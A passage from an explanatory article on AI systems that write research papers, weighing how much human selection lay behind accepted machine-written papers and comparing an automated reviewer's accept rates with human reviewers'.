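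People did not edit the papers, but they selected the most promising outputs at every stage. They chose the final three by whether the idea fitted the workshop's topic, the code correctly implemented the idea, and the formatting was right. Lu and colleagues argue that this selection only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with many others. That is true, but someone would still have had to find those three, which takes some of the judgement that the system was supposed to automate.

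*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a study in which people intervened in more ways. Agents combined pairs of published papers into new ideas, and the team prompted models to review them. Before choosing the final four, the team asked the researchers who wrote the original papers whether each idea was good and feasible. Three of the four projects then failed. The team also decided when to end most of the failed experiments, although one of the agents was designed to make that decision.

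The fourth project produced a paper on detecting jailbreaks, one of 48 that the Agents4Science conference accepted from 254 submissions. That 19% acceptance rate is less demanding than it sounds, because the conference required an AI system as first author and the paper therefore competed only with other machine-written work. Three of the paper's four reviewers were also AI systems, and the human reviewer gave it a borderline acceptance.

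Both successful papers reported that a method had not worked. Negative results can be valuable, and the ICLR workshop asked for them, but a weak idea can also lead to an acceptable paper of this kind if the experiments are careful. But Trehan and Chopra list poor taste in designing experiments among six recurring failures. Both systems used models from 2025, which are now well behind the best, so current models might do considerably better.

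Machines could also take over the filtering if they could judge papers well enough. The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer, which Lu and colleagues found about as accurate overall as human reviewers, but it made different mistakes. On papers from 2025, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected, while the human comparison group accepted 17%. It missed fewer good papers, but its false acceptances matter more when most candidates are bad. If one machine-written paper in ten deserved acceptance, about 15% of the papers the automated reviewer accepted would be good, compared with 24% for the human reviewers.

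An objective score can sometimes replace human judgment in selecting ideas, as it did in Anthropic's August 2026 study of alignment failures. The safety projects in the fellowship competition had no such score, so three people had to choose among the model's 40 proposals.
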